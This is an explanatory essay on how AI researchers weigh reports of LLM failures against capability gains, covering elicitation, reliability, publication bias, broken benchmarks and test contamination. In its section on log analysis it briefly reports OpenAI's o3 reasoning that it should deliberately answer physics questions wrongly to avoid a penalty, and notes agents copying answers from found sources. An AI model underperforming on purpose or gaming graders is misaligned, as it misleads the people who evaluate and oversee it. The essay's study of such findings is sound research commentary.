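# How AI Researchers Weigh Findings of Model Limitations Against Capability Gains

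## What counts as a limitation finding, and why it is hard to compare with a capability gain

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Readers of LLM research tend to weigh two kinds of result against each other. A limitation finding is a report that a model, or a class of models, fails at something. A capability gain is a report that a model can do something earlier models could not, or can do it better. Forecasters, regulators and research funders use both, and they often have to decide what to believe when one paper reports a failure and another reports a breakthrough in the same month.

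Limitation findings are hard to compare with capability gains, partly because researchers use "negative result" for at least four different things, and different evidence would overturn each. It also takes much less evidence to show that a model can do something than to show that no model can.

### Basic terms

During training, the developer shows the network a fragment of text with the last word hidden. The network predicts the word, and the training procedure adjusts the network if the prediction is wrong, as Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes. Most LLMs share a network design called the transformer. Many also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer that gives the model more steps of computation. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, largely through reinforcement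 learning, which rewards the model for solving problems whose answers are easy to verify. Developers of all the major general-purpose models now use this method, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in the publication Transformer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Scores can mislead when the training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. For its benchmark, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to those human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts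 success half the time.

The frontier model is the most capable model publicly available at a given date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) defines it as the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure on which GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4, for example, was at the frontier in early 2023 but was surpassed long ago.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, reasoning time and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do. METR connects the model to a scaffold (software that gives it tools and manages its steps), adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for around a thousand runs in all. Reviewers check for runs in which the model got the score without doing the task or ran short of budget. This process takes at least a week or two. Pasting one question into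 a free chatbot is also a test of a model, and its result can be reported in the same form, as a sentence about what the model did.

### Four things called "negative results"

A null result is a report that a proposed method did not improve on existing ones. Researchers get one when an experiment cannot reject the hypothesis that the new method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024, *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*). The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, produces many null results. METR interviewed two of its most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). A failed training trick does not show what the trained model can or cannot do. To refute the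 null result, someone would have to implement the same idea and get a speedup larger than the noise between runs.

An observed failure is a result from testing a particular model on a task. In early 2023, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply. Quanta Magazine reports that it was right 59% of the time on pairs of three-digit numbers and 4% of the time on pairs of four-digit numbers. The team also gave it logic puzzles about who lives in which house. GPT-4 always solved the version with two houses and two attributes each, and never solved the classic version with five houses and five attributes each. A single LLM that can multiply would refute the general claim that LLMs cannot multiply, but it would not refute the finding that GPT-4 scored 4% under these conditions, which is wrong only if the team made a measurement error.

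An impossibility theorem is a proof that a formally defined class of systems cannot do something under stated assumptions. Binghui Peng and colleagues studied composition, which means combining facts, such as who Chopin's father was and when that man was born, to answer a question about the father's birth date. They proved that a single-layer transformer cannot solve such tasks if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent the questions. An experiment cannot refute a theorem, but it can show that the assumptions do not fit a system people use. Modern LLMs, for example, have dozens of layers. Peng and others later proved limits for multilayer transformers too, but Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that a chain of thought lets a transformer handle a wider class of problems.

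Evidence that a trend is slowing is about the rate of progress rather than any single model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that its agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Faster growth on the same work in later months would weaken his argument. He also compares progress with a forecast, and progress can fall short of a forecast without slowing down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours was 23% in March and 46% in October.

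Claims about a slowdown also need to specify a domain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development. In the same round of tests, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose correctness is harder to check.

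Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, so there is no scale for judging whether progress is "accelerating" or "hitting the wall". That seems right for general capability. It applies less to a measure such as task length, which has its own units, though even there the choice of analysis can change the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which flattened the trend without any change in the models.

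### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

Write $S(m,e,X)$ for "model $m$, under elicitation $e$, does $X$". The two claims then have different logical forms:

$$\text{"}m\text{ can do }X\text{"}:\ \exists e\; S(m,e,X) \qquad\qquad \text{"models cannot do }X\text{"}:\ \forall m\,\forall e\; \neg S(m,e,X)$$

One well-checked success proves the claim on the left. A failed test rules out only one pair of $m$ and $e$, while the claim on the right covers every prompt, tool, budget and successor model, including those not yet built.

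Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do but a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the system's best performance. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, in the original version of a test. With a scaffold from another team, Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

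Something similar happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results. Its developers ran Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold and published the score. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed them that the same model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes three days of validation, after which the team declared the benchmark solved. The team also found grading errors that counted against the model, so both the scaffold and the grading had lowered the original score.

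Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. That is fair for a single test with a single prompt, but too pessimistic for every failure. If many testers with good tools and large budgets all fail, a user with the same model and similar tools should expect to fail too, at least for now. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for misuse, where the only relevant capabilities are those that humans can elicit. Still, repeated failure never rules out a capability entirely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that a model with a true success rate of about 2.3% could still fail all 128 of 128 attempts.

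Convincing examples of model failure have also become expensive to collect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says its enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

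Claims of capability gains need scrutiny too. The success has to be real, and in METR's speedrun experiment the apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The claim also has to stay within what was tested. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but real work is not drawn from that set, so the score may not carry over. "AI can do cybersecurity" is a class-level claim, a conclusion about AI in general drawn from tests of particular models, and it overreaches in the same way as "AI cannot reason".

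### Capability and reliability

The formula above counts a model as able to do $X$ if it does so once, but many people mean more than that by "can". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that standard, a single success is weak evidence of a capability, and many disagreements over what models "can" do are really about success rates.

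A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, calls 50% a low bar and complains that nobody has the figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. Since its 50% and 80% trends look alike, it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. This is a reasonable guess, but Marcus is right that nobody has measured it.

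An average also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. METR found that on tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A user can learn to avoid the tasks the model always fails, but has to check its work every time on the unpredictable ones.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and also reworded instructions and injected faults. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their score for consistent outcomes is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ across tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five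 failures also score 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Across 24 months of model releases, they found only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks, although models had become noticeably better at estimating their own chances of being right. The evidence is narrow because the study used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and its newest models date from mid-2026. The study is still the best direct evidence that reliability can lag behind capability.

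This matters less when failures can be discarded, as when a mathematician uses a proof checker to throw out ninety-nine bad proofs, than when they can't, as with a wrong bank transfer. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but an unacceptable autonomous system. Lewis points out that for something like a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

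### Two opposed complaints

People who think the research community handles this evidence badly disagree about which way it errs. One complaint is that the field ignores limits because gains bring money and prestige. Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers treat better performance as a stand-in for a paper's worth, so researchers drop ideas that do not beat the best existing score. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, accuse AI companies of showing off one achievement after another with the press's cooperation. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the popularity of METR's chart shows how easily flawed research can win over experts when it lends rigor to a story they already accept. These critics are accusing the field of overclaiming, which means stating that systems are more capable than the evidence shows.

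The opposite complaint is that the field keeps repeating limits that no longer hold. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, named this habit underclaiming and documented it in papers that cited the failures of old systems as facts about current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor describe how this might happen today. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools, its abstract concludes that LLMs fail at diagnosis, and by the weekend a headline extends that conclusion to AI in general.

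Both complaints could be true. Bowman grants that hype is real and harmful, and Karl and colleagues suspect that reports of established methods failing get published more easily than reports of new methods that brought no improvement. A field could well leave null results unpublished and still keep citing observed failures for years. But the complaints lead to different predictions. If money and prestige suppress findings of limitations, papers about failures should be scarce or get less attention than papers about gains. If old findings of limitations keep circulating, papers about failures should be easy to find, and papers that cite them should often omit which model failed.

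## Which limitation findings and null results get published

Researchers publish thousands of papers about what LLMs fail at. *Reproducibility* (2025), however, argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, so neither they nor governance experts can see well what current AI cannot do. It attributes this to journals rejecting such papers, the time that writing them up takes from other work, and the low chance that they will be cited. This explanation comes from research on other sciences. In AI, it fits null results about new methods fairly well but fits observed LLM failures badly, since those are often published.

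### Counting the papers

The survey *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2026) counted papers on the limitations of LLMs. It drew on 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. About 227,000 came from arXiv, where researchers often post papers before peer review. The other 18,578 came from peer-reviewed venues, mostly Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, plus ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

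The team first filtered papers by keyword. They took 50 papers about LLMs and 50 about other things, picked out the terms that were much more common in the first set, enlarged both sets and repeated the process until they had 90 keywords. That left 64,110 papers with at least one keyword in the title or abstract. Some keywords, such as "hallucination" and "jailbreak", refer to limitations, which biases the sample toward limitation papers. The bias is probably small, since the list also includes "LLM" and "language models", which nearly every paper on the subject uses.

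An LLM then rated each remaining abstract from 0 (no mention of LLMs) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). To check these ratings, people rated 445 of the abstracts by hand. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The best classifier, Llama-3.1-70b-Instruct, scored 0.74 against the human ratings, and the humans scored 0.75 against each other. That is good agreement for a task this subjective, although one master's student alone rated 195 of the 445 abstracts, and the classifier tended to rate too high.

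In their survey, Kostikova and colleagues counted 14,648 limitation papers, meaning those the classifier rated 3 or higher. These made up about a tenth of LLM papers in early 2022 and over 30% by the first quarter of 2025. In those years, LLM research's share of all papers grew more than fivefold in the reviewed venues and nearly eightfold on arXiv. Limitation papers grew faster, by a factor of more than 12 in the reviewed venues and more than 28 on arXiv.

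Reasoning was the most common topic of limitation papers in the reviewed venues, at 36% under one sorting method and 26% under another. Topics on arXiv were more mixed, and their ranking depended on the method. Social bias (17%) and security risks (16%) ranked ahead of reasoning (11%) under one method, while a loose category called "trustworthiness" ranked first and reasoning second under the other. Over the three years, arXiv's limitation papers shifted away from bias and generalization and toward security, alignment and multimodality (combining text with images or other media).

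The survey uses "limitation" broadly. The team gave the classifier an example of a paper that deserves a 4, which describes attacks on software that detects machine-written text. The evidence quoted from its abstract includes the "strong capability" of LLMs, which malicious users could exploit, so the danger comes from models being good at something. Papers about the cost of running LLMs also count. Fewer than 14,648 papers therefore report a model failing at a task, but the survey does not show how many fewer.

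Its figures allow a rough test of whether peer reviewers block limitation papers, though the team did not run one. Papers rated 4 or 5, which make limitations a major focus, make up 14.3% of LLM papers in the reviewed venues and 14.1% on arXiv. If reviewers were rejecting many of them, the share in reviewed venues should be clearly lower. The comparison is crude, because arXiv covers more fields and a few more months, and some papers are in both groups. It also misses papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a rejection.

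### How authors use the limitations they mention

Of the 445 hand-rated abstracts, 383 mention LLMs and 277 mention a limitation of LLMs. Most of the 277 do so only briefly. The classifier found nearly the same split in the full set.

| Place of the limitation in the abstract | Rated by hand | Rated by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brief mention | 169 (61%) | 24,721 (63%) |
| Moderate detail, but not the main focus | 62 (22%) | 7,331 (19%) |
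| Major focus or sole subject | 46 (17%) | 7,317 (19%) |

A typical brief mention of a limitation comes from a 2024 conference paper. Its abstract notes that LLMs are often overconfident about questions with no definite answer, which justifies the training method it then proposes. In another paper, the limitation is the main result. That paper tests whether transformers can combine simple algorithms they have learned into new ones, finds that they mostly cannot, and adds a theorem on why such learning can be inefficient.

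The split implies that researchers publish limitations freely when they also propose a fix. Someone who proposes a fix needs a problem to solve, and a reviewer is unlikely to object to an opening sentence about hallucination. But such a sentence adds little evidence, because it may well repeat an earlier paper's finding instead of reporting a new test, and it need not say which model failed.

This reading goes a little beyond the data. The annotation guide lists "justification for a new method" as one example of a brief mention, but nobody counted how many of the 169 abstracts propose a fix. Some of the 62 in the middle row surely do too, since the classifier's instructions reserve that rating for abstracts that put more weight on the solution, method or results than on the limitation. A fix is clearly not required, though. The 46 abstracts in the last row are 12% of all the LLM abstracts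 in the hand-rated sample, and the classifier found more than 7,300 like them in a little over three years.

### Null results about new methods

Karl and colleagues use the term "novel method negative result" for a new method that fails to beat the old ones, and "existing method negative result" for an established method that does worse than people expected. Most observed failures of LLMs are of the second kind.

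Negative results about existing methods have led to influential research. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and others described how the training signal in recurrent neural networks, an earlier design for processing sequences, fades as it passes back through many steps. In 1997 this problem led to long short-term memory, an architecture built to avoid it. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, also started a line of research. Karl and colleagues give no comparable success story for a new method that failed to outperform existing ones.

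They trace the shortage to incentives. Reimplementing and testing other people's methods would be useful, but researchers have a much better chance of publishing new ones. People who must publish regularly avoid projects that are likely to fail. Beating the best existing score can also take a lot of computing power, which favors those who have it. Several groups can each spend months and a computing budget on the same bad idea because none of them can read about the others' failures.

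Karl and colleagues argue this without counting anything, and they admit to being frustrated that their own papers were rejected for uncompetitive results. Counts are available from neighboring fields. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse. Solving fluid equations is very different from LLM research, so the percentages don't apply there, but LLM researchers also choose which baselines to compare their methods with.

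Lee also cites a comparison from psychology that shows how strongly publication can favor positive results. In a Registered Report, the journal commits to publishing a study whatever the outcome. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of 71 such reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Machine learning has no widely used equivalent. Karl and colleagues note that registering experiments in advance has not caught on there, and suspect that the field moves too fast for it.

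One objection to publishing more null results is that a good method can fail because researchers chose the wrong settings (hyperparameters), tested it on the wrong problem or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a tiny improvement can come from a lucky setting or a convenient choice of datasets. In several public competitions, the winner's margin was smaller than the noise in the scoring. For both kinds of result, they recommend careful experiments and reviewers who insist on them.

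A null result is harder to establish than a positive one, because one good setting is enough to show that a method can work, while showing convincingly that it can't requires a search through many settings. But inventors want their methods to succeed, so they have good reason to tune them well. Their reports that a method failed therefore deserve some weight, though they would deserve less if null results became an easy route to publication.

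Lee proposes three labels for reported failures: one for failures caused by a flawed experiment, one for sound experiments that found no effect, and one for cases where nobody can tell which happened. Failures of poorly tuned methods would often get the third label. Lee wants more failures published because LLMs can now search through them easily, but warns that many low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. Lee proposes experiments to test these claims but does not report any.

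Karl and colleagues propose eight remedies. They want special tracks and workshops for negative results, including in subfields, and they want researchers who publish successful papers or win competitions to describe what they tried first. They also ask teachers to cover failures, and funders and conferences to support replication. The last two remedies would change peer review. Reviewers would judge a null result partly by how surprising it is and how well the authors explain it, and conferences could try a two-stage review in which reviewers make an initial decision on the idea and experimental plan before seeing any results. The two-stage review seems the most likely to change what researchers submit, since a disappointing result could no longer get a paper rejected in the first round. Replication has gained some support. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, lists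 a "Call for Reproducibility" among its 2026 calls for submissions.

Two workshops already invite negative results. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", held at NeurIPS, features unexpected ones from across machine learning. The "Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP" (natural language processing) invites unexpected or negative results that matter for future research, expose problems with current methods or correct common misunderstandings. Karl and colleagues found little recent activity at an online journal for negative results in NLP and machine learning, and a special issue of another journal was never followed by another. They argue that one workshop a year for the whole field gives researchers no realistic chance of publishing. The workshops also cover more than null results about new methods. The 2023 theme of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" was failure modes of foundation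 models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, and papers on those failures already had plenty of outlets.

### Acceptance, awards and citations

The most direct test of bias would compare acceptance rates for papers that report failures, gains and null results. No such comparison seems to exist for LLM research. It should be possible, since the platform OpenReview makes many reviews public and ICLR alone received nearly 20,000 submissions for 2026, according to a count Lee cites. Researchers would need to label a sample of papers by type of result and check which were accepted.

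Awards are easier to check, and they go to limitation findings fairly often. Yue's *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), written with seven co-authors, won a best paper award at a workshop on AI for mathematics in July 2025. NeurIPS (2025) then made it one of three runners-up for its main awards. The paper is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method that developers use to train reasoning models. Many researchers believed that it teaches models new ways to reason. The team compared trained models with the base models they started from, using a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving it is

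$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better than the base models when given one attempt, but worse when given many. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10%. With 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one. The team concluded that current training of this kind makes models find correct answers more reliably without adding new reasoning patterns, and that six popular versions of it perform about the same. The award committee called this a "critically important negative finding" and hoped it would lead to better training methods.

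NeurIPS also gave a best paper award to "Artificial Hivemind", which tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models write strikingly similar answers. One of the two top awards at ICLR 2026 went to "LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation", which measures a marked drop in performance when users give incomplete instructions over several turns (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). The committee discussed the age of the models in the study and decided that the conclusions were still relevant. ICML, another large machine learning conference, named "The Flexibility Trap" one of its two Outstanding Papers in 2026 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). "The Flexibility Trap" finds that diffusion language models, which can fill in a text in any order, use that freedom on reasoning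 tasks to put off the most uncertain words, and their solutions become less varied.

The three conferences honored 17 research papers in all, excluding position papers and an award for older work. According to the committees' descriptions, at least four of the 17 report a limitation. Of those four, only "The Flexibility Trap" offers a ready fix, a simpler training method in which the model generates text from left to right. "Artificial Hivemind" provides a dataset of 26,000 real user requests, with 31,250 human judgments, and the conversation paper provides a testing method that others can apply at scale. Yue and colleagues mainly overturned a belief the field relied on. A limitation paper therefore does not need to offer a fix to be honored, but it seems to help if it gives other researchers something to use.

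None of the 17 appears to be a null result about a new method. The closest is "The Polar Express", an algorithm for training neural networks, which received an honorable mention at ICLR. Kamath and colleagues write that its empirical improvements were "at times modest" and that the committee valued its principled approach. The award is a small counterexample to the complaint that only performance counts. A NeurIPS best paper on attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate words to each other, compared more than 30 variants and recommended one simple change. Results for the variants that helped less could thus be published alongside the successful one, much as Karl and colleagues recommend.

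All this concerns only the very top of the field. ICLR's committee of 12 started from a list of 36 candidates, and its choices are weak evidence of how most reviewers treat ordinary limitation papers.

There is even less evidence on citations. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the paper by Yue and colleagues third among all NeurIPS 2025 papers, using citations in research papers and patents. This shows that a limitation finding can be highly cited, but not how often that happens. *Decoding Large-Language Models* (Kaya and Ghosh, 2024) reviewed 61 papers on LLMs from 2016 to 2023 with at least 150 citations each. It classed 44% as aiming to improve performance and 18% as investigating how models work or what they know. These categories overlap, and "investigating" covers papers that found strengths as well as weaknesses. The review also didn't compare these papers with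 rarely cited ones, so its figures can't show whether a paper on a limitation is less likely to become highly cited.

No one seems to have done a good comparison of how often LLM papers are cited when they report limitations and when they report capability gains. A useful comparison would match papers by venue, year and topic. Until someone does that, the claim that negative results go uncited is a guess when applied to LLM failures.

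### What companies publish

Companies publish failures of LLMs, including failures that affect products like their own. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page (2026) offers code for reproducing the conversation paper's experiments and displays the paper's ICLR award. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate for its research agents, which means they failed at more than half of the tasks.

The attention paper relied on industrial-scale computing, and the NeurIPS committee commended the sharing of its results at a time when there has been "a move away from open sharing" of research on LLMs. The remark applies to all results, but companies have an extra reason to withhold failed training experiments. A rival can learn from a null result which expensive experiment to skip, while anyone with access to a released model can discover its failures and publish them. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model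 by Bobtcheff and others, in which publishing negative results benefits both society and the competing researchers so long as the competition is not winner-takes-all. Building frontier models is probably close enough to winner-takes-all for companies to withhold null results. Lee also lists competitive risk and intellectual property among the unsolved obstacles to publishing failures.

Outsiders can learn much more about what released models fail at than about which ideas for improving them failed. Even for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, METR relied on interviews to learn about the failed ideas. A forecaster who wants to know how often such ideas fail inside AI companies has very little published evidence.

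## How testers select failures and successes

Testers start selecting failures and successes before anyone writes a paper. They decide which questions to include, which tools and how many attempts to give the model, and which scores to report. Any of these choices can make a model look worse or better than it is, and a reader who sees only the final percentage usually can't tell whether this has happened.

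### Tests built from a model's mistakes

Adversarially collected test sets are benchmarks that generally contain only questions a particular model got wrong. A writer makes up a question, sees the model's answer immediately and keeps trying until the model fails. The organizers usually reward writers for finding failures.

Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions and a model answers 95% correctly. The organizers discard those 950 and publish the other 50 as the test, on which the model scores 0%. A much weaker model that answers only 60% correctly would also score 0% on a test made from its own 400 mistakes. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. The scores can also mislead about other models, because a model similar to the one used to select the questions will tend to make the same mistakes and do very badly whatever its overall ability.

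The model would score exactly zero only if it repeated its mistakes. LLMs usually have some randomness in their answers, so the same model might get a few of the 50 right on a second run. Even a careful person could score 0% on a test of this kind, because many language tasks involve judgment calls on which any one person will sometimes disagree with the majority. A test made only from those disagreements would mark all of that person's answers wrong. Bowman found papers that used adversarial scores without saying how the organizers had picked the questions. In one of them, Talmor and colleagues took the scores as showing that language models ignore negation.

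Adversarial questions are still good evidence against a claim of reliability. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) compares them to the trick questions psychologists use to study biases in human thinking. He cites a study that tested GPT-4 on a false-belief task, which asks what a person who lacks some piece of information will believe. GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some versions and scored zero on two of five variants. Because the testers reported the passes as well as the failures, a reader can see that the model's success depended on details that shouldn't matter, which failures alone could not show.

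### Weak setups, broken tasks and unread logs

CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce scientific results, and one researcher's change of scaffold helped to "solve" it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a cleaner comparison by running several models in several scaffolds on a corrected set of 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of them in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, so that scaffold isn't simply bad. But someone who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was about half as good as Opus 4.6 at this work. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, GPT-5.4 solved one more task than Opus 4.6, though with a higher reasoning setting.

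How researchers train a model for an experiment can matter as much as how they prompt it. The "reversal curse" paper reported that a model trained on facts in one direction, such as who wrote a book, could not answer in the other direction. *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* describes a rerun with invented books and authors. The model failed when its training examples split each fact between the user's question and the model's reply, but answered in both directions when the replies contained the whole fact. The post gives no figures, so it justifies repeating the experiment properly but does not yet refute the original finding.

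Testers can often catch such problems by reading the log of what the model did, but most agent benchmarks report only whether it passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where logs changed the interpretation of a score. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Some models that refused a task scored zero, the same as models that tried and failed. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. The team also studied an airline customer service benchmark and found that errors and ambiguities in its tasks had understated by nearly 50% the rate at which agents succeed in five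 out of five attempts.

Checking logs can also lower scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)* reports that an agent distributed with TAU-bench, another customer-service benchmark, had real test examples in its prompt. The leaderboard's evaluators noticed only after they had finished testing the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability? (2026)* audited logs from 15 benchmarks. On one of them, Frontier Science, two models passed 494 of 960 runs, but about two thirds of those passes were misleading, mostly because the model had found the source and copied the answer. If the misleading runs didn't count as passes, the pass rate would drop from about 51% to about 17%. Frontier Science was an extreme case, since the rate of confirmed problems was under 22% in every other set of logs, and five sets had none.

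Some tasks have flaws that no scaffold can fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, and a model solves a task if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that did not appear in the bug report, so many correct fixes failed.

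That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. As models solve more of the sound tasks, broken ones make up a larger share of those left, so the last failures on a benchmark are often poor evidence of a model's limits. OpenAI benefits from finding that flawed tests explain its models' failures. An audit of failures alone also can't find tests that accept wrong answers. Nadgir and colleagues also checked passing runs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts in the older version of CORE-Bench.

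### Comparing models with people

A low score may only mean that the test is hard. Fodor notes that on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while non-experts with full use of the internet managed 34% and guessing would give 25%. A model that scored 60% would be close to the experts, though it would look mediocre to a reader used to school exams. Nadgir and colleagues timed people reproducing published results, and one fifth of the sessions without an AI agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished. Readers would need that figure to interpret a report that an agent "failed to reproduce the paper in three hours".

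A human baseline can also strengthen a limitation finding by making it much harder to blame the model's errors on a confusing test. Fodor cites a study in which ChatGPT judged grammatical sentences more accurately than people did, but was right about only 35% of ungrammatical ones, compared with 75% for people.

He also warns against reading too much into a model matching human scores. Experts did four times as well as non-experts on GPQA's hardest questions, but only twice as well on the easier ones. LLMs scored about the same on both, which suggests that they reached their answers differently from people. This makes it riskier to assume that a model with an expert's score will do an expert's job, though it doesn't make the answers less correct.

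### Test answers in the training data

Contamination is the best-documented way for a score to overstate ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating (2026)* tested for it directly in four public base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The team showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four programming problems in a row, including a typo in the original.

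The team counted an item as leaked only if the full question and the reference answer both matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
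| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment gives no credit for problems the model could have solved anyway, so it cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates how well the model can program. It can also miss some memorization, because it doesn't detect reworded copies. The small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3 matter as much as ERNIE's large one, because they show that a base model can score well without having memorized many test items.

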